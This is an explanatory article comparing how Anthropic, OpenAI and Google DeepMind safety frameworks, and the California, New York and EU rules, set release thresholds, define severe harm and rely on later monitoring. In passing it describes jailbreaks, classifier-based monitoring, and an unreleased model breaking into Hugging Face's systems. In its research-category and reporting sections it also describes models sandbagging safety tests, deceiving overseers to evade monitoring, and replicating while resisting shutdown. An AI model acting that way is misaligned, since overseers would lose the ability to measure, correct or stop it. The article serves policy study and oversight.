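# How frontier AI safety frameworks divide risks between release thresholds and later monitoring

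## What the frameworks are and the two kinds of check they rely on

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and managing the most severe risks of its most capable AI models. These frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. They write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Examples of frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies set formal thresholds for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and handle most other harms through ordinary testing, usage rules and monitoring after release.

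Companies test for the listed catastrophic risks before release and keep watching for them once a model is public. They also test for other harms before release and watch for them afterwards, but they publish no level of ability at which one of these harms would hold up the release. Some thresholds take effect while a model is still inside the company, before anyone has proposed to release it.

### The if-then idea

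A company that trains a new model does not know in advance what the model will be able to do. If it waits until the model turns out to be dangerous before deciding how to respond, it will already have paid for the training, its competitors may be close behind, and staff who want a delay will have to argue for it under pressure. So companies write a conditional rule beforehand: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must exist first. People who disagree about when, or whether, a model will be able to help a novice make a pathogen can still agree on what should happen if it does.

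Anthropic gave the plainest statement of the rule in an earlier version of its policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. (Since February 2026 it has no longer promised this regardless of what its competitors do.)

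To write such a rule, a company has to define the "if". Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then asks what minimum capability the model would need for each path to work. That minimum is a Critical Capability Level, the company's main kind of threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) set out one of the first for biology. It observed that many dangerous pathogens are out of reach for non-experts because they lack the knowledge to obtain and misuse them, so a model reaches this level if it can supply that knowledge.

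In the same document, Google DeepMind planned "early warning" tests that a model would pass before reaching the threshold, leaving time to act. It aimed to repeat them with every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model passed before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols to keep the model from crossing the threshold unprotected.

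A threshold of this kind describes an ability. Nobody needs to have misused the model, or even to have tried.

The "then" is a safeguard, which is any measure that makes the ability less likely to lead to harm. Some safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove its built-in protections, so theft can undo all the other precautions. Other safeguards govern how people use the model while it runs on the company's computers. The company trains the model to refuse certain requests, screens questions and answers with separate filtering programs called classifiers, and restricts who gets access. Users try to get around these measures with jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Much of the work before a release is looking for jailbreaks.

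The idea has spread well beyond the three companies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of the policies that followed. All twelve contain safeguards on deployment, and eleven contain measures to secure the model weights. Only nine have capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment, so a company can have safeguards without specifying which ability would make it stop.

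Companies have several reasons to publish their frameworks. Employees and outsiders can hold a company to a public rule, and Anthropic has said it hoped others would take its policy as an example. California's Senate Bill 53 also now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk, as METR notes. But Anthropic and OpenAI address that law in separate documents, and Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

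### The three frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, OpenAI followed with a beta version on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. Anthropic published a second version in October 2024, as did Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. Google DeepMind published a third in September 2025, and Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend its Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards in training and deployment. The announcement came after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another had shown signs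 of exceptional hacking ability.

The table gives the latest versions.

| Framework | Version and date | Risk areas with thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
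| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | 2, April 2025 (revision announced August 2026) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | An internal governance body |

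"Misaligned" here means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The risk areas for Google DeepMind are those that METR listed for version 3.0. Version 3.1 added a lower tier in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner. The entry on who decides at Google DeepMind comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, and is less specific than the other two. In all three cases, people inside the company decide.

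### Thresholds, ordinary tests and monitoring

The companies rely mainly on two kinds of check, thresholds before release and monitoring after it. They also use ordinary tests before release, which have no published threshold.

A release threshold is a capability level at which a developer must have specified safeguards in place, or make a specified argument, before releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before it launches a model that has reached a relevant threshold. Anthropic's current policy lists, for each threshold,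 the safeguards the company plans and the argument it thinks any developer should be able to make.

Such a threshold is a commitment the company imposes on itself. Its own staff judge whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and they can change the threshold in the next version of the framework. But because the threshold is public, outsiders can compare what the company did with what it wrote, and complain if the two differ.

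With an ordinary test, the company measures something before release and acts on the result if it sees fit, but has published no level at which it must act. A company can test for a harm this way for years. In 2024 Google DeepMind was already testing its models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but it had no threshold for any of them and listed them only as candidates for its framework. Version 3.0 of the framework included them. The seriousness of the harm can hardly explain the earlier omission, since a nuclear weapon was just as destructive in 2024. OpenAI places some such dangers, including nuclear and radiological risks, in an intermediate group called Research Categories, for which it is still developing tests and accounts of how the harm would come about.

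Post-deployment monitoring means watching how people use a released model and how the model behaves, to detect and correct harm. Anthropic (2026) describes one way to do this, in plans that date from October 2024. Classifiers screen conversations as they happen. A slower system then reviews them again, with a cheap model scanning everything and passing whatever looks suspicious to a stronger one. When the system detects a new jailbreak, staff patch the vulnerability and retrain the classifiers, and they can adjust the model's instructions until the patch is ready. This depends on the company running the model itself. If someone steals the weights, or the company gives them away, users can run the model where the company cannot monitor it.

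A company can also offer monitoring as one of the safeguards that satisfy a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer would probably need ways to quickly detect and act on violations of its usage rules, among other measures, to protect against known biological weapons. So for a listed risk, the company has to be able to argue before release that its monitoring will work.

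### One model through all three

Heron is an invented model whose maker works under rules like OpenAI's. Late in training, testers ask whether Heron could give someone with a basic background in biology meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. They find that it could, which meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology, so the company must add safeguards. It trains Heron to refuse, adds classifiers, tightens access to the weights and hires specialists to look for jailbreaks. The specialists find one within a week, and the company repairs the classifier and has them try again. The company then sends its advisory group a report on Heron's abilities and another on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. If the specialists had kept finding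 jailbreaks, the rules would have prevented Heron's release.

During the same weeks, another team tests how Heron talks to users in emotional distress. It responds badly in 2% of the test conversations, and in 0.5% after some retraining. Someone in the company has to decide whether that is good enough, and may well say no and delay the release. But the company has never published a number or description of what counts as good enough, so outsiders have no rule to check the decision against.

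A month after Heron goes public, the monitoring system detects a cluster of accounts that have been using Heron to write hundreds of letters from imaginary residents against a candidate for mayor. The company closes the accounts, but many of the letters have already gone out. That week the same system flags a new jailbreak that a user has used to extract part of a laboratory protocol, and staff block the jailbreak. The same monitoring team handles both cases. But because only the biological harm had a threshold, the company had to satisfy itself that its protections would hold against that harm, though not against the political one, before anyone outside could use Heron.

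Heron's first threshold mattered only for its release. For a real model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the constraints began earlier. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused all internal work with Astra except work that met stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, because with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, it released Astra to the public with strengthened protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Even the highest threshold in the framework therefore sets conditions for a release and does not forbid one. Google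 DeepMind also applies checks to internal use, extending its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025).

A company can also hold models back on broader grounds. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic had written into its policy that spring that it might pause when the policy did not require it.

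### Where the lines fall

The companies disagree about which harms need a threshold. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation, meaning models that someone could use to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. In April 2025 OpenAI had decided to handle persuasion outside its framework, through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for cyberattacks, and Astra reached OpenAI's highest level for them. Anthropic's current table of thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks.

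All three companies say that their frameworks are for the most severe harms, but severity alone can't explain which risks they list unless they hold very different views of how bad manipulation or a cyberattack could get. OpenAI's other criteria include whether the risk can be measured and whether the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. Whether a harm can be remedied would help explain the division between checks before release and later monitoring. Monitoring helps when a company can notice a harm and put it right, but much less when the first instance can't be repaired, so the checks before release should cover irreversible harms. The division may instead follow severity, what testers know how to measure, or something else, such as which tests each company had ready when it wrote its list.

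## How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI defines severe harm with a figure. Anthropic relies on the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic", and Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" from "significant" without defining either word. California and New York have set far lower figures than OpenAI's in law, while the European Union lets each company that signs its code set its own scale. The same harm can therefore count as catastrophic in a company's legal filing but not as severe in its voluntary framework.

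### The companies' definitions

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe once it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI doesn't say how bad an injury has to be to count as grave, or over what period it would add up the harm.

Some of the dangers on OpenAI's list could do far more harm than this minimum. The company estimates that a new pathogen as deadly and as easily spread as the worst known ones could kill millions. It gives no death toll for AI self-improvement. There, it fears that AI research could speed up until the company's oversight can't keep pace and people lose control of the system. OpenAI doesn't describe how that could lead to thousands of deaths.

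Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense to mean the worst harms advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats (those to humanity's survival or long-term future) and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It comes closest to a measurement in a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, which concern it if they could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. That pandemic killed millions of people, roughly a thousand times OpenAI's minimum. Anthropic makes this comparison only for novel weapons. For known ones, it refers to "catastrophic damages" without giving a comparison.

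A plain meaning can cover harms that nobody knows how to count. Anthropic's table includes sabotage by an AI system that would raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, and automated research that could upset the balance of power between countries. But people can disagree in good faith about what the plain meaning covers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, which would meet OpenAI's figure, but whether they destabilised global systems is debatable. An outsider who wanted to hold Anthropic to its definition in a similar case would first have to show that the event had destabilised global systems.

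Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes two grades of harm. Critical Capability Levels are for severe harm, and the newer Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger a lighter process, are for harm that is "significant but not severe". The glossary uses these words to define both kinds of level but doesn't define the words themselves, so a reader can tell only that severe harm is worse than significant harm.

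For most misuse risks, the company sets the critical level where a model would add "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 1.1%, it adds 100 expected deaths a year. The phrase could mean that the added expected harm must itself be severe, in which case 100 deaths may be too few. It could also mean added expected harm from events that are severe when they happen. The model would then reach the critical level, since an attack that kills 10,000 people is surely severe. The wording allows both readings, but the second fits better with the rest of the framework, which is about paths to severe harm.

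All of these definitions concern the harm a model adds, but the companies measure it against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's for misuse is a world without generative AI. A new model appears to add less harm when the baseline includes more AI.

### California and New York

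California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's "thousands" of people is at least 40 times the statute's casualty threshold, and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times the damage threshold.

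But the law covers fewer kinds of event. It counts harm only if the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyberattack in which a criminal gang directs the model step by step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if it costs $50 billion. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks do cover help to human attackers.

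The statute also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The other source can't be a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

California's law doesn't ban a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it, but they choose their own thresholds. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but that review doesn't cover the harm figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

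Developers have to report some incidents that are much smaller than a catastrophe. The theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, is a "critical safety incident" if it results in injury to even one person. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

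New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a different minimum for severe harm. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives it as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she complained that it put broad obligations on large models without being specific enough, and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

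The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the same three kinds of event. In both states, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property. Otherwise, an embarrassing incident could reach the $1 billion threshold just by lowering a large company's market value. New York has a shorter reporting deadline than California, at 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that an incident has occurred. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

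### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", without setting a casualty figure. Those duties are in force, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold for frontier models in California and New York.

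A company can meet these duties by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). Signatories estimate how probable and severe each systemic risk is, and may express the result as a word such as "critical", a grid, or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. They then define tiers of risk and explain how they use them to decide which risks are acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, and if necessary keep the model off the market or recall it.

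This duty is stronger than California's because a release depends on the answer. But each company writes its own test, so one signatory could set its threshold at 100 deaths and another at 100,000. Both would comply if they could justify their thresholds to the AI Office, the EU body that receives their reports.

The EU covers a wider range of harms than either state. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, and includes damage to democratic processes among its examples. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

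This matters most for manipulation, which neither state's definition includes. For most systemic risks, the European Commission lets a signatory use another criterion if tiers aren't suitable, but not for the four specified risks, which include manipulation. A company that signs the code therefore has to define a measurable level of manipulative ability that its model has not yet reached, and can't rely only on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind has such a level in its main framework, though it calls the level exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025, and Anthropic's framework has no row for manipulation.

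BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a two-day deadline for reporting that a model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines therefore depend partly on whether the damage can be reversed.

### The documents written for these laws

OpenAI uses one document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to address legal requirements in both California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026, saying that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks and that the new document applied parts of that framework to particular legal duties. OpenAI names the new document as its framework under the California law, so the law requires OpenAI to comply with it.

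The minimum level of harm in this document is close to California's. OpenAI includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. California's statute also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 30 would exceed its figure but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI gives its figure as one example of a systemic risk, so its definition could still cover such an attack.

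The much lower floor for severe harm did not lower the thresholds for biology. OpenAI's new document has three tiers for biological and chemical risks, and the second and third are worded the same as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. A model crosses a threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, whether severe harm means thousands of casualties or 50. The top tier for cyberattacks also matches Critical. Testers can measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but can hardly measure whether the weapon would kill 60 people or 6,000. The definition of severe harm has much more influence on which kinds of danger go on the list than on where the thresholds lie.

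The new document adds risks from nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, none of which is a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework. Some of these additions are limited. OpenAI still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and explains that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside classified work. For loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers, the highest for a model that tries to evade human control in ways monitors can't reliably detect. It calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement.

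OpenAI's published summary of the framework it uses in the EU has a heading for manipulation among the tiers but lists no levels under it. OpenAI believes these risks "may be best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after deployment, and less well by evaluating the model beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the EU's requirement for a measurable tier. The full framework may include such a tier for manipulation, but the public can't check.

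Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's Senate Bill 53. Anthropic explains that it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it gives most priority, rather than expand it to address every obligation. The law requires the compliance framework to cover nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks that a model carries out unsupervised. None of these has a row in the voluntary policy's table, so someone who read only that policy would miss Anthropic's published commitments on cyberattacks.

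### One disaster or a total

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and its conversations lead one user in 500,000 to suffer a grave injury in a year. That makes 2,000 people, but the injuries happen in different countries and on different days, and no single case looks like a catastrophe.

OpenAI's figure is thousands of people, so these injuries reach it. The definition doesn't require them to come from one event, and OpenAI sometimes describes its risks as the sum of many events. At the High threshold for biology, it fears that attacks will become more likely and more frequent, and at the High threshold for cyberattacks, it fears a greater volume of the attacks that already happen. But OpenAI gives no period, so whether injuries reach the figure depends on how long one counts them. At half the injury rate, the chatbot would injure 1,000 people in the first year and reach 2,000 only at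 the end of the second.

In California and New York, the same injuries don't count because they come from 2,000 separate incidents with one victim each. Two million such incidents wouldn't count either. The injuries probably also wouldn't qualify by type of event, since a harmful conversation doesn't involve help with weapons or a model escaping control, and would rarely amount to a crime such as assault.

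MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of California's Senate Bill 53 counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a product treated its users in the same harmful way for a year, a lawyer might have argued that this was a course of conduct, though the draft also required a dangerous capability. The draft set the threshold at more than 100 casualties, a figure that also appears in an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law halves that number and counts only harm from a "single incident", which it doesn't define. If a faulty update led 60 people to injure themselves in one afternoon, a court might have to decide whether that was one incident or 60.

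Under Anthropic's definition, 2,000 scattered injuries would fall far short of severe harm, however they were counted. Its standard for novel weapons refers to "events", but COVID-19 was itself a total of hundreds of millions of separate infections over several years. People call it one event because the infections formed a chain. The chatbot's injuries also have a common source, but a company can withdraw a chatbot, whereas each infection could cause more infections.

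Under Google DeepMind's wording, 2,000 grave injuries a year might qualify if the expected harm has to be severe, but not if each event has to be. In the EU the company decides, and it could reasonably treat the injuries as a risk to public health. But the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter insist that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The injuries may therefore not count if a chatbot from three years earlier would have caused the same ones.

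| Text | People | Money | Does a total count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Could count; not specified |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | No figure; COVID-19 as yardstick for novel weapons | No figure | Not specified |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | No figure | No figure | Depends on the reading of "expected harm" |
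| Senate Bill 53, in force (California) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, excluding share value | No, single incident only |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 (New York) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, excluding share value | No, single incident only |
| Code of Practice, voluntary (EU) | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides |

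### The case for a high floor, and against it

OpenAI defends its high bar by saying that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the bar. A company has a limited number of people who can design a biology test or judge whether a safeguard will hold. If it sets formal thresholds for thirty harms, the team that should be looking for jailbreaks in the biology safeguards may spend the month before a release writing reports on the other twenty-nine harms.

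The argument is stronger because these products have so many users. If a company with a billion users counted total harm, a floor of 50 people would make any harm that happened to one user in 20 million severe. That would include almost everything that can go wrong, even accidents that happen because someone was looking at a phone. A low floor is workable only if it applies to single events, as in California, and a company that wants to count totals needs a floor in the thousands or higher.

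Leaving scattered injuries to monitoring is also practical, because they are hard to detect before release. If an injury happens to one user in 500,000 each year, testers would have to follow about 1.5 million people for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Once the chatbot is public, the same rate produces five or six injuries a day.

However, injuries to 2,000 people are equally serious whether they come from one explosion or 2,000 separate conversations. A rule that counts only single events treats the explosion as a catastrophe and ignores the conversations, no matter how many people they hurt. When a product's users double, so do the injuries, even if the model hasn't changed and is no closer to any threshold.

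Monitoring could also miss many of the five or six injuries a day, because most would happen away from the screen and the company might never hear of them. If the same billion people suffer 100,000 such injuries a year for other reasons, the chatbot has raised the total by 2%, an increase that is hard to notice and hard to attribute to it. As with Heron, testers can, without waiting for an injury, measure how often the model responds badly in test conversations. A company could publish a limit on that rate for a harm that reaches its own definition of severe.

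A high minimum for severe harm is sensible, but it can't justify leaving out every diffuse harm. The 2,000 injuries meet OpenAI's minimum, so if the company sets no release threshold for them, they must fail one of its other tests.

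## How a kind of harm gets a release threshold

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with formal thresholds, if the capability creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The risk must meet all five criteria, so the 2,000 chatbot injuries could count as severe and still be excluded for failing any one of the other four. Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish lists of risks without a similar set of criteria for inclusion.

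OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly inspired the criteria. Two months earlier, Meta (2025) had published four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta wanted criteria it could put into practice and use to make decisions based on evidence. OpenAI kept three nearly word for word, replaced "catastrophic" with its own definition of severe harm, and added "measurable". OpenAI's staff judge whether a risk meets the criteria, after an assessment that can draw on academics, industry bodies and the US government.

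### Plausible, measurable, severe and net new

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. In biology, for example, a model might explain to a novice how to grow a pathogen, and the novice might then grow and release it. Experts can examine each step and ask where the model makes a difference. The criterion excludes dangers nobody has thought of and dangers people fear without being able to say how they would happen.

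OpenAI (2023) promised in its first framework to search continually for "unknown unknowns", but it dropped the category in 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially when models act on their own. Another review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the change, saying that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. It is hard to see how a company could write a threshold for a danger it hasn't identified, since it wouldn't know which model capability to test for. But it can still look for new dangers, which was most of what OpenAI had promised.

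To call a risk measurable, OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Testers therefore need a way to score the ability and a reason to think that a higher score means more danger. Questions about troubleshooting laboratory work meet both conditions, because someone trying to make a pathogen would run into the same problems. A general chemistry exam would also produce a score, but a model could do well on it and still offer little help to someone trying to poison people.

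A risk area meets OpenAI's severity requirement if at least one plausible scenario in it reaches the minimum level of harm. Most cyberattacks do far less damage than that, but cybersecurity meets the requirement because a few could reach the minimum.

OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if people could not have achieved it at that scale, at that cost, or with that kind of attacker in a baseline year, such as 2021. A government could have made a biological weapon in 2021, but a biology student making the same weapon alone would be net new, as would an attack at a hundredth of the earlier cost. Because AI makes many things cheaper, this criterion probably excludes little beyond harms for which a model is no more useful than a search engine.

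### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's fifth criterion covers outcomes whose severe harms people feel at once or whose harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". It excludes only harms that are both slow and feasible to remedy. A cyberattack that shuts down a country's payment systems and causes $300 billion in losses would qualify because people feel the harm at once, even if the banks restore every account within a month. A pathogen that takes weeks to make anyone ill can also qualify if no vaccine or treatment exists.

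The criterion therefore doesn't require a harm to be irreversible. Meta's framework comes closer to requiring this, because it defines "catastrophic" effects as large in scale, devastating and "potentially irreversible". The attack on the payment systems might not meet that definition. OpenAI substituted its own definition of severe harm, which counts financial damage as well as loss of life, and left out the only condition that would have required every harm on the list to be potentially irreversible.

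Sudden harms are worth including even when people can repair them, because monitoring works only if there is time to act between the first sign of trouble and the worst of the damage, and a sudden harm leaves no such time. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly gives as one reason for treating some risks specially that their impacts "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

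The criterion is hardest to apply to a slow harm that people could repair early but not late. The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, describes one in which people come to depend on AI to supervise important systems, their own skills fade, and eventually they can no longer step in when something goes wrong. If the system is a power grid, for example, engineers could take back control in the first year, but after fifteen years the ones who knew how may have retired.

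This harm would meet the criterion if OpenAI judged it by the fifteenth year, but not by the first, when feasible remedies still exist. The definition begins "once realized", which favours the later date, when the dependence is complete. But "inevitable" favours the earlier one, since a harm that engineers could have prevented for years was hardly inevitable. OpenAI doesn't say which reading it intends.

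OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement suggests the later date. OpenAI tracks this risk as "potentially irremediable" and describes it as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track. One sign of the Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. The company could presumably stop in the first of those months. By thezvi's arithmetic, it would have gone through at least three generations of models, and probably four, by the time it could confirm the sign. So OpenAI tracks a harm that it could stop early on but perhaps not later.

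Meta seems to favor the opposite approach. It notes that some catastrophic harms may not meet its criteria because they "unfold gradually" or are partly remediable, and leaves them to other safety processes. A gradual harm that nobody could undo should still meet the criteria, since either condition is enough, but Meta doesn't mention that case.

The answer also depends on whether the product or the injury needs remedying. The company could retrain or withdraw the chatbot within days of discovering the problem, but that would not undo the injuries, and each victim felt the harm immediately. If the chatbot injuries fail OpenAI's fifth criterion, the company must be considering the product, or a total harm that builds up slowly, rather than the victims.

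### Research Categories

Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria go into OpenAI's Research Categories. OpenAI promises to study them and to share summaries of its findings where it can, but it sets no High or Critical level for any of them. The five are:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without a person directing it
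- sandbagging, or doing worse on a safety test than under real conditions
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that oversee the model
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, spread and resist shutdown
- nuclear and radiological threats.

Some risks have no release threshold because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. OpenAI argues that some of the rest cause no direct harm but could weaken the protections against other risks.

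In 2023, OpenAI set thresholds for nuclear weapons, putting them in the same category as chemical and biological ones. Nuclear weapons easily meet the criteria for severity and suddenness, and one built by a small group would also be net new. The main difficulty is measurement, because much of the necessary expertise is classified and testers without access to it can't fully check whether a model's advice would work. The case is also weaker on plausibility, since a group with perfect instructions would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. Meta likewise leaves nuclear risks among those it calls "emerging" because the main obstacle is getting the materials, which a model can't supply.

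OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, and tests whether they do. Even thezvi, who disliked much of the new framework, accepted this change as sensible prioritisation. Google DeepMind instead has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. So a company can write a threshold that covers nuclear weapons, though that doesn't make the nuclear part any easier to test.

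The case for moving autonomous replication is weaker. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level for autonomy if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. OpenAI would then have stopped developing it until safeguards lowered the risk. It reasoned that people would find such a model very difficult to control and that the model might adapt to attempts to shut it down. That kind of harm would be about as irremediable as any on the list, and also net new.

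In 2025 OpenAI said that its threat models for replication, meaning its accounts of how the harm would unfold, were not yet mature enough. A mature account is hard to write because OpenAI's definition requires the AI model to commit illegal acts that add up to severe harm without using any ability that OpenAI already tracks. That rules out hacking and biological weapons and leaves crimes such as fraud, and it is difficult to describe how those would kill thousands of people.

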